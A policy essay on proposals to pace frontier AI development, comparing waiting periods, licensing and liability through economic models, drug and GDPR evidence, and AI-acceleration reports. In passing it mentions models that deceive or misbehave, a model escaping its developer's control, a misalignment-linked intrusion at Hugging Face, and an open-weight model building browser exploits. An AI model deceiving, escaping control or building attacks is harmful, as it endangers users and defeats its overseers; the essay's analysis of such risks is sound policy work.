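The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Constantin presents it as the choice Sacks recommends. The directive expressly covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers strictly liable, so an injured person does not have to prove carelessness. Claimants must still prove that the product was defective and caused their injury. But courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or its causal link to the injury when technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. These powers should help claimants when harm is hard to trace to a model.

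The comparison with Sacks's position is only partly right, because the EU combines liability with regulation in advance through its AI Act.

The directive also excludes much of the harm a frontier accident might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. They cannot claim for property or data they use only for work. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used the directive to recover the cost of the July intrusion. A manufacturer also escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. A company whose model caused harm through an unforeseen form of misalignment would probably try that defence, and courts will have to decide how much the industry's own public warnings count against it.

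## The cost of slower innovation and what the extra time would buy

Liability lets each company choose its own speed, whereas a waiting period or an approval regime slows careful companies as well as careless ones. Much of the loss falls on people who would have used what the careful companies built. Opponents of a mandate think its supporters greatly underestimate that loss.

Amodei's own beliefs about AI strengthen the objection. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before doctors could cure it. If he is right about what AI can do, the kind of delay he recommends would leave other families in the same position.

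People injured by a new product can complain publicly and sue, but people who die waiting for a medicine that does not exist yet, and their families, would probably never know what faster innovation could have offered them. Regulators therefore hear much more about the harm they allow than about the benefits they delay. Lost growth is just as hard to see, and it accumulates, because a country whose boom starts a year late stays poorer than it would have been for as long as the boom lasts.

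Delay can also leave people less safe. The research institute Epoch AI ran a controlled test in which an open-weight model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Attackers can download models like that regardless of US law. Any rule that kept better models from the people who write and distribute patches would help attackers.

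### "A DMV for AI"

Sacks also predicts that an AI agency would create "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval", as Kahn reported. The worry is that delays would grow even under a sensible rule, because the agency enforcing it would be blamed for accidents but get no credit for speed.

The history of US drug regulation gives this some support. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1962 Congress removed that default and required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The US General Accounting Office found in 1995 that approval had taken an average of 33 months for applications from 1987 and 19 months for those from 1992. Delays can therefore shrink, but it took decades and a good deal of political pressure.

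Amodei's waiting period also starts at 60 or perhaps 90 days, and he would let an agency "increase it substantially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In June, Amodei worried that governments' early actions on AI were at least a year behind the technology. A government that slow to impose a rule might be equally slow to relax one that was no longer needed.

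Kahn replies that many industries thrive under safety rules. He repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that San Francisco's sandwich shops face more rules than OpenAI or Anthropic do, and notes that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. He concedes that regulation somewhat limits their number but thinks the public is better off with food safety rules, and he makes the same argument about cars.

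These examples counter the claim that regulation would seriously harm an industry, but they are little help in predicting the effects of requiring approval before release. A restaurant needs a permit to open but not to add a dish. In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that a new model meets federal safety standards, and the regulator can order a recall later. Aircraft are a closer parallel to licensed AI models, since the Federal Aviation Administration must certify each new type, which it says can take five to nine years. Airlines have thrived and flying has become extremely safe, but new types of airliner are rare, so whether the system counts as a success depends on how much one values new types.

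### What a waiting period costs

METR's time horizon gives a rough estimate of how much models improve in a given period. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. At that rate, 90 days is about 0.8 of a doubling, 60 days is a little over half, and the 14 days that Anthropic has adopted are about an eighth.

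Those figures are for one wait. For repeated waits, suppose a company takes six months to produce each new generation of model, the law adds three months to every cycle, and all progress stops during the wait. Progress that took six months then takes nine, so the doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 5.4. Over two years, the time horizon grows about 22-fold instead of about 100-fold. The second row of the table repeats the calculation with a doubling time of seven months, which METR estimated in January 2026.

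| Doubling time without a wait | Two-year growth without a wait | Doubling time with a wait | Two-year growth with a wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 100-fold | 5.4 months | about 22-fold |
| 7 months | about 11-fold | 10.5 months | about 5-fold |

In both rows, the company is eight months behind where it would have been after two years, even though the gap between 100 and 22 looks enormous. Exponential growth makes a modest delay look like a huge loss when one compares levels on a fixed date. Opponents of pacing will prefer to quote the levels and supporters will prefer to quote the months, but both figures come from the same calculation.

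Even eight months is an upper bound, because a waiting period would not stop all progress. Researchers could keep using the previous model, new chips would still arrive, and customers could use the new model from the day of its release. Much of the work on the next generation could also happen during the wait. A company that already spends weeks testing each model before using it widely would lose even less time.

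Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect in more detail, assuming that a wait of 60 to 90 days starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the median case, this delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, delays the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, which attracted far more attention, sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects that this figure is slightly too low.

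These medians come from wide distributions. Lifland also wants a much longer slowdown, and so has some incentive to describe the present proposal as mild. Still, the reasoning is sound, and it suggests that the waiting period in Amodei's outline would cause a delay of months, not years. The delay from an approval regime is harder to estimate, because it lasts until a model passes and nobody knows how long that would take. In the title of its update, METR also describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", so testing could take longer with each generation.

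### When a delay is worth it

A delay costs the benefits that people would have enjoyed sooner. In return, it may lower the probability of a catastrophe. If *Δp* is the fall in that probability, *V* is the value of everything the catastrophe would destroy and *B* is the value of the benefits forgone, the delay pays when

*Δp* × *V* > *B*.

As an extreme case, suppose AI would lead to a technology that ended all deaths, and pacing delayed it by a year. About 60 million people would die during that year, or 0.75% of the world's population of about 8 billion. The delay would prevent as many deaths as it caused, on average, if it lowered the risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about 0.75 percentage points.

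For a technology that prevented one death in ten, the delay would need to lower the risk by only 0.075 percentage points. A two-month delay, as in Lifland's median case, would need to lower it by only 0.125 points, even if the technology would have ended all deaths.

Lost growth belongs in *B* as well. Suppose a year's delay left American incomes 2% lower for the next 40 years. Without discounting, that adds up to 80% of one year's output, or roughly $70,000 a person. US agencies value preventing one death at around $10 million, so each person's loss is about as bad as a 0.7 percentage point increase in their risk of dying. This calculation is crude, but it shows that concerns about growth are not trivial.

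Nobody has measured *Δp*, which depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. Suppose a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk exists. If the risk is 10%, the year removes one percentage point, and the delay is worthwhile even against a technology that would end all deaths. If the risk is 1%, the year removes a tenth of a point, and the delay is worthwhile only against the technology that would prevent one death in ten. When people with the same values disagree about pacing, it is often because they start from different estimates of the risk.

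### Jones on growth and Bostrom on timing

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), asked how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it. In the simplest version, each year of AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People stop using the AI when another year of growth is no longer worth the risk, and then live on at the level they have reached. They should stop when

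*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, counted in years of consumption. With these numbers *g*/*δ* is 10. Jones puts *v* at about 6 in the United States today, so people should start using the AI and stop when they are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of income is worth the same, *v* rises slowly. People use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If extra money loses its value somewhat faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), *v* reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher, so people stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. This one assumption changes how long people use the AI roughly ninefold, and economists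 don't agree on the coefficient's value.

Jones then assumes that AI lengthens lives. People accept much more risk in this case, because extra years do not lose their value the way extra money does. If AI halves mortality, the one-off risk that even cautious people accept rises from a few per cent to about a quarter or more. The case for haste is therefore much stronger for medicine than for consumer goods, and opponents of pacing do well to lead with medicine.

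In the simple version, the risk per year is fixed and people can only choose when to stop, whereas pacing is meant to change the risk. The result depends only on the ratio of *δ* to *g*, so slowing down helps if it cuts the yearly risk by a larger proportion than it cuts growth. A rule that lowered growth from 10% to 7% and the risk from 1% to 0.5% would leave people better off. If it lowered the risk to only 0.8%, they would be worse off, because they would face more risk for each unit of growth.

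The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions about timing in two papers, mainly because they count different people. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counts everyone who might ever live. Delay then means the loss of vast numbers of future lives that unused stars could have supported. But extinction would prevent all of those lives, and Bostrom calculated that lowering its probability by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. On that view, the medical and economic losses from a 90-day wait matter very little.

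*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only people alive now. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, in this case old age. An average person has perhaps 40 years left. If ageing were cured and people then kept the death rate of a healthy young adult, that would rise to about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching superintelligence and never launching it, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − *P*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *P* is the probability of catastrophe, which means any *P* below about 97%.

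The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 10 years to the 40, people should refuse any risk above 20%. The figure also depends on comparing launch with no launch at all, whereas a waiting period only delays launch. Once Bostrom allows safety to improve with time, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls faster than people die in the meantime, much as in the break-even rule. For many settings his answer is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

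Although Bostrom's paper favours speed, his brief pause resembles Amodei's waiting period, which starts once the new model exists and delays one of the most dangerous uses. But Bostrom's pause would come once, near the end, whereas Amodei's would come with every significantly better model. Bostrom also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### What earlier regulation did to innovation

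Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen made one of the most careful estimates in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). In France, many labour rules start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The economists matched administrative records on French firms with their patents and compared firms on either side of this threshold. The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, where growing would trigger the rules. When demand for their exports rose, firms just below the threshold increased their patenting much less than other firms.

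They fitted a model to these patterns and estimated that the rules act like a tax of about 2.5% on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5 to 6%. Most of the loss comes from firms innovating less, rather than from changes in the number or size of firms. The rules reduce small improvements but have little effect on radical inventions.

A loss of 5 to 6% is real but far from "hobbling". However, the French rules concern works councils and other employment matters, and they don't make anyone wait for permission. Their threshold is a closer parallel to pacing, because an AI law that applied only above some level of capability would give developers a reason to stay just below it, as French firms stay below 50 employees. That effect is unwanted in labour law but may be part of the aim of pacing, provided that the threshold is in the right place.

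Drug approval involves an actual wait. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman compared the number of new drugs reaching Americans after the 1962 law with the number he expected from the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size. The number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. He found little evidence that the missing drugs were mostly useless, and concluded that the law had cost patients more than it saved them.

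A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as the possibility that the easier discoveries had run out. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas (1978) therefore used Britain, which had lighter rules, as a control. Over the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and about sixfold in the United States. The British fall presumably had nothing to do with the American law. If regulation caused the rest of the American fall, the law roughly doubled the research cost of each new drug, which is still a large increase, though smaller than Peltzman's raw figures suggest.

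In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines, which sped up approvals. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), by Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues, estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that, on extreme assumptions, drugs approved under the new system that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of 56,000 years of life, far fewer than earlier access saved.

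Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. An AI regulator with a fixed number of days to judge a model would also be tempted to approve something it did not yet understand.

The drug studies are the best evidence that opponents of licensing have. They show that requiring approval before release can cause many deaths, and that officials can remove some of the delay without much loss of safety. They apply less well to the worst risks from AI. Officials can withdraw a bad drug after it has harmed some patients, so the harm from approving drugs too quickly is limited and becomes visible in time to act. Philipson and colleagues could put an upper bound on that harm, but no one can do so for a model that escapes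 its developer's control.

### The models that Washington held back

In 2026 the US government ran something like an unintended experiment in delay. In June the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and a directive forced the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and its stronger model, Mythos 5. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports that the White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad rollout of GPT-5.6, and that OpenAI released it in stages instead. Mythos returned on a limited basis after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress".

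Sacks responded by warning that the administration deviated from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology said "this is how you crash the U.S. AI market". Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the news "hugely bearish" and expected investors to value AI companies less highly.

There is little sign of the crash. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose 38%, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by mid-August, a period that included the suspension. The figures come from unnamed sources cited by Bloomberg and summarised by Kahn. Revenue might have grown faster without the suspension, and one company's sales do not measure its customers' losses. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a few weeks' delay would cripple a leading developer.

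Nobody has published an estimate of the wider cost, but the British government is working on one. According to Kahn's summary of a Financial Times report, officials were assessing what would happen if the country lost access to frontier models, partly because of the June restriction. They feared that even short delays could hurt productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks.

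Mark Pincus, who has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Axios that he supported clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". So some of the damage may have come from uncertainty, which a published rule would reduce. But Siméon Campos, a start-up founder, warned that companies could "game" a clear benchmark.

These cases also show that a rule's effects depend on what it delays. The government delayed customers' access, which imposed the costs that British officials are trying to count, but an order to suspend access does not by itself stop a company's own researchers from using the model. Amodei's waiting period would delay researchers and not customers. The summer's restrictions are therefore better evidence about licensing than about pacing.

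### Why time might be useful now

Supporters of pacing have to show that the extra time would achieve something. Amodei thinks the first calls for a pause, in 2023, failed that test. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about the risks of powerful AI, he writes, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can misbehave in ways that matter, so he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities and spent them on alignment. He also wants time for the public to debate how society should use AI.

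The point about 2023 is a good one, and it helps explain how someone could consistently oppose the earlier pause and support pacing now. But if the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn from them about the models of 2026, the same may be true of today's models and those of 2028. Amodei's argument depends on present models resembling the dangerous ones closely enough for researchers to learn from them, and the Hugging Face attack is his best evidence that they do. The point about 2023 also favours a wait with each new model over one long pause at the present level.

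Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough and thinks "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. If safety needs a decade of work, a modest proposal such as a two-month delay might barely reduce the risk. Under the break-even rule, the delay would still be worthwhile if each month of work helped about equally, but not if the benefit came only at the end of the decade. Lifland proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible and then seeking an international agreement. Someone who agreed that safety needs many years but thought such an agreement impossible could reasonably conclude that pacing was not worthwhile.

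Other evidence suggests that AI could make the extra time more productive. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and asked them to propose and test their own hypotheses. Given a similar amount of time, five to seven days, the models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23%, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that works on innovation policy. One experiment with two people is weak evidence, and the problem had a measurable score, which the hardest questions about alignment lack. If the result holds more widely, stronger models would get more safety work done each week, so delaying them would slow safety research too.

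A waiting period like Anthropic's partly avoids this problem, because only safety staff can use the new model for the first two weeks. Of the policies under discussion, it most directly changes the balance between safety and capability instead of delaying both.

### Moving resources out of risky research

In a guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress propose a way to get much of the benefit of pacing without its main drawback. Under their definition of pacing, the government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power out of that research. Some of these resources would go into spreading the benefits of existing AI, for instance by building applications like AlphaFold, which predicts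 the shapes of proteins. The rest would go into making models safer and society more resilient, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in widely used software.

On this view, slowing one kind of research need not slow innovation overall. Years of laboratory work, trials and manufacturing separate a higher benchmark score from a new drug that benefits patients, and today's models could already help with that work. If those steps are the bottlenecks, moving effort towards them could make medicines available sooner. Fist and Khan even suggest that AI capabilities might still progress faster than they do today, since the thresholds would apply in a world where automated research had made everything much quicker.

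The second post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* by Fist, Khan and colleagues, sets out what the government could do in advance. They wanted measures that would be worth having even if automated research turned out to be harmless, and ruled out any that would slow the spread of existing AI much or create a regulator that someone was likely to misuse. For example, they would give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. CAISI would then draft the thresholds and plan how to move researchers and computing power while keeping the companies commercially viable. Crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of such a move.

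They would also fund technology to verify how data centres use their chips, which by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on. They warn that without progress on it, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because a regulator that cannot tell risky research from harmless computing can only stop both.

They write that they "aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides", especially if government implements it badly. One reason they give for preparing anyway is that if a serious accident happens first, frightened politicians may choose a much cruder measure, such as the recently proposed ban on AI data centres. That ban would slow research and also deprive everyone else of computing power.

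The plan answers the innovation objection well in principle, but it has practical difficulties. Chips can switch from research to serving customers within hours, but a specialist in training language models cannot easily become a drug chemist. Companies already have a strong reason to build profitable applications, so if they now choose automated research instead, they must expect it to be more profitable. An incentive would have to outweigh that expectation, which might make it expensive. Even so, the proposal is harder for sceptics of regulation to oppose, since most of its early steps slow nobody down.

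### Whether progress is accelerating

The urgency of all this depends on whether AI is speeding up AI research. The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company's progress has doubled in speed compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, but its range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That could mean anything from a modest improvement to a transformation.

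Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic wants a law against developing AI too fast, yet it has withheld from the public the best evidence that it is doing so itself. Its commercial reason is understandable, but the redactions weaken the case it is asking Congress to accept.

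This report has substantially changed the forecasts of people who follow the subject closely. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times faster. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. They now expect AI to be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report.

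Epoch AI's index of capabilities, however, showed no recent speedup as of August, as Fist and Khan noted. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend in November. That weakens the evidence against a speedup, though one model does not establish a new trend. Mowshowitz thinks the public record is misleading because companies have stronger models internally, and that the acceleration appears once those are included.

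*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed sceptical case, using data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. Benchmarks imply that AI can complete tasks, at an 80% success rate, that are 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google found. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. Since Anthropic has not released comparable data, Naam's evidence and METR's come from different companies, and both could be right.

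In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the METR report strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do AI research by itself, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Experiments need computing power as well as ideas, and a shortage of chips could still hold research back later, even though it has not done so yet.

If the sceptics are right that new models barely help to build their successors, a waiting period would achieve little but also do little harm. Going without a new model for 90 days slows researchers only to the extent that the model would have helped them build the next one. Licensing would delay a release for as long as the tests took, whether or not the model could speed up research. Doubts about acceleration are therefore a much better argument against licensing than against a waiting period.

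### Idle time and spare chips

A waiting period does not oblige a company to do more safety work, and a law cannot easily make companies use the time well. A company's capabilities researchers could spend 90 days using the old model to plan the next one, then move faster when the wait ended. Anthropic has moved staff to safety work during its delay, but it did so voluntarily, and a company that had opposed the law would have less reason to do the same. Amodei's fifth principle deals with this better because it would block models that reached a threshold without matching gains in safety, though a regulator would have to judge those gains.

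A pause could also end in a sudden jump if companies stop training larger models while chips continue to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If total capacity grows at a similar rate, the industry would have about a quarter more computing power after a 90-day pause and about six times as much after two years. The first model after a long pause might then skip several steps that researchers would otherwise have studied one at a time, and some of the delay would be lost.

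This is a strong objection to a long pause that ends on a fixed date. It is much weaker against short waits during which companies may still train new models, because little hardware would lie idle. The Institute for Progress plan falls in between. Chips that serve customers or run drug simulations are doing useful work, but a company could switch them back to training almost immediately if the restriction ended. A regulator could reduce the jump by raising the limit in stages, but the slowdown would then last longer and cost more.

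## Whether a mandate would protect the largest companies

A mandate that slowed AI development might harm the public and still be profitable for the companies under it. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, David Sacks thinks that is the purpose of Amodei's November outline. Sacks called the outline obvious "regulatory capture". "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially when a company sells a single family of models. He thought the plan would fail the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses build for their own use.

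Sacks has made this charge for over a year. After California passed its AI transparency law, SB 53, in 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Some of Anthropic's own backers agree. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned that the safety rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly. Lonsdale's warning is more credible because he has invested in Anthropic and would profit from that oligopoly, although he also backs other technology companies.

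The objection that a mandate would protect the largest companies includes several complaints. Audits may cost small developers a larger share of their revenue. A speed limit may keep today's leader ahead, and open-weight developers may be unable to pass safety tests. A weak federal law may also override stricter state laws. Evidence for one complaint can count against another, since the complaint about audits is that rules are too strict and the complaint about state laws is that federal rules are too weak.

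### Why economists expect capture

In the standard account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Suppose a rule moves $1 billion from 100 million customers to five companies. Each customer loses $10 and each company gains $200 million, so the companies hire lobbyists and the customers barely notice. Stigler thought industries with enough political power would try to control who could enter the market. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

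Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) how such rules win public support. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers liked the laws because their legal competitors had to stop selling for the day. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. In the AI version, people who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists and the frontier companies are the bootleggers, and Anthropic's critics say it is both.

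On 7 December, Amodei published on X a long defence of Anthropic's lobbying, which the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 translated in full in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that he had read public choice economics, which studies how self-interest shapes government, to see whether the capture charge held up. He concluded that capture does happen in some industries, but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense.

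His best evidence is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety measures for the most expensive models. He says all the big companies hated it, and OpenAI, Google and Meta did publicly oppose it before the governor vetoed it. Their opposition suggests that they did not expect the bill to benefit them.

However, the same post also gives Stigler's followers some support. Amodei judged that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail if every large AI company opposed it. He says SB 53's author had to compromise to get a large company other than Anthropic to be neutral. On this account, the largest companies had something close to a veto over California's AI laws. This is a form of capture, but it leads to rules that are too weak, whereas Sacks complains of rules that are too heavy.

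### Fixed costs and exemptions

Sacks's point about fixed costs is correct as arithmetic. If audits, evaluators and extra security cost every covered developer $50 million a year, that would be less than 0.1% of revenue for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in August, and 10% for a developer with revenue of $500 million.

The usual reply is that a mandate can exempt smaller companies. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied to Sacks in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", as The Decoder reported. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's own 2025 proposal for a federal transparency law suggested thresholds of around $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion a year in research and capital spending. Amodei's November outline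 would bind only companies at or near the frontier. A firm that adapts a small model to process insurance claims is far from the frontier, so most of Sacks's "long tail" falls outside the plan he was attacking.

His objection would be much stronger against a law with a badly drafted threshold. Sacks has also argued that safeguards for advanced systems could burden smaller companies and independent developers more heavily, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. A threshold set at a fixed amount of computing power would cover more developers every year as chips got cheaper. A law could also treat each adapted version of a large model as a new model. SB 1047 would have done this for some adaptations that cost more than $10 million.

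Exemptions also make a law less protective. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customise until few guardrails remain. An exemption wide enough to satisfy Sacks would probably cover some of these models.

### What happened under Europe's data protection law

The best evidence on compliance costs in the technology industry comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018.

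*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The economists found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half in the following quarters. They estimated that consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps in the long run, not counting any gain in privacy.

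Investors pulled back too. In a 2018 working paper, Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture funding in the EU and the United States. Relative to American start-ups, European ones had 17.6% fewer weekly deals after the law took effect, and their average deal was 39.6% smaller.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tests most directly whether the GDPR benefited large companies. The researchers tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the law taking effect, websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of these changes had faded by the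 end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

These large effects show that a law aimed partly at the biggest technology companies can help them. But the GDPR applies to a two-person app developer as well as to Google, while a revenue threshold would exempt the small developer. Some of the lost apps may also have depended on the careless handling of data that the law was meant to stop. The investment study covers only the law's first months, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave. So the GDPR is good evidence that small companies need an exemption, but weak evidence that a law with one would entrench large companies.

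One of its effects could still occur under an AI mandate. The websites may have kept the large suppliers partly because they trusted them to comply. Similarly, a hospital might prefer an AI model that government-approved evaluators had examined to an unexamined one from an exempt start-up. The exemption would not prevent this, and could make it worse by marking the start-up as unchecked. Letting small developers volunteer for the same tests at public expense would help.

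### A challenger that arrives two years later

At the frontier, compliance costs probably matter less than the speed limit itself. Whether a speed limit protects the leaders depends on whom it slows, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose a law with a 90-day waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue. When it starts, it covers the leader and its closest rival, which is three months behind, but not a challenger that has $100 million in revenue and is twelve months behind. Without the law, all three would progress equally fast. Under the same upper-bound assumptions as before (each generation takes six months to build, and developers make no progress during the wait), the covered companies progress at two-thirds of full speed.

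In the first two years, the leader makes 16 months of full-speed progress and the challenger makes 24. This closes two-thirds of the gap between them, so proponents are right that pacing slows the leaders most as long as smaller companies are exempt. In January 2029 the challenger's revenue passes $500 million and the law applies to it too. The gap after that depends on which models trigger the wait. The table gives the gap in months of full-speed progress.

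| Date | No law | Wait after every better model | Wait only after models that advance the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| January 2029 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| January 2030 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

If a mandate requires a wait whenever a company improves on its own best model, a challenger slows to the leader's speed and stops catching up. If it requires a wait only for models that advance the frontier, the challenger continues at full speed until it catches up a year later.

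The choice matters even more to the closest rival. If companies must wait after every better model, the rival stays three months of progress behind the leader, but that progress now takes four and a half months. The leader can therefore sell the world's best model for 50% longer before its rival matches it. If companies must wait only at the frontier, the rival catches up in nine months.

Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to models that advance the frontier, so it would hurt the leading company. Lifland assumed in his forecast that a legal wait would apply to every incremental improvement, and a wait of that kind would help the leader. Karpf considered Anthropic to be winning the race in September, so the choice between these two rules could be worth a great deal of money to it. This, which has little to do with start-ups, seems to me the most serious form of the capture charge.

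The example is too favorable to the challenger. A company with a fraction of the leader's money and computing power is unlikely to match its speed, and investors who foresee the cost of crossing the threshold may invest less. The challenger might also avoid growing past the threshold, like the French firms that stay just below 50 employees. The exemption also reduces safety, because the challenger spends two years racing with no outside evaluator and ends up close to the frontier.

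An approval regime could raise a further barrier if it applied only to new models. The leading companies could keep selling their existing models, while a challenger would need permission to build one equally good. The United States made this mistake with power plants in the 1970s, when it set strict pollution standards for new plants and largely spared existing ones. Owners then kept old, dirty plants running longer.

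### Open-weight developers

A rule can treat all developers alike and still be hardest on those that publish their models' weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can do none of these, and a user with modest skills can train the safeguards away. If a rule required a waiting period before a model could be used for AI research, the developer would have to delay the release until the period ended, because it couldn't stop people who had the weights from using them for research at once.

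In July, most of the large technology companies signed an open letter against banning open-weight models. Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not signed by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Anthropic wrote that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed," should undergo mandatory safety testing, as quoted by Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*. Iaso, a software developer, argues that Anthropic's demands amount to a ban anyway. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) similarly accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban whatever makes the models good.

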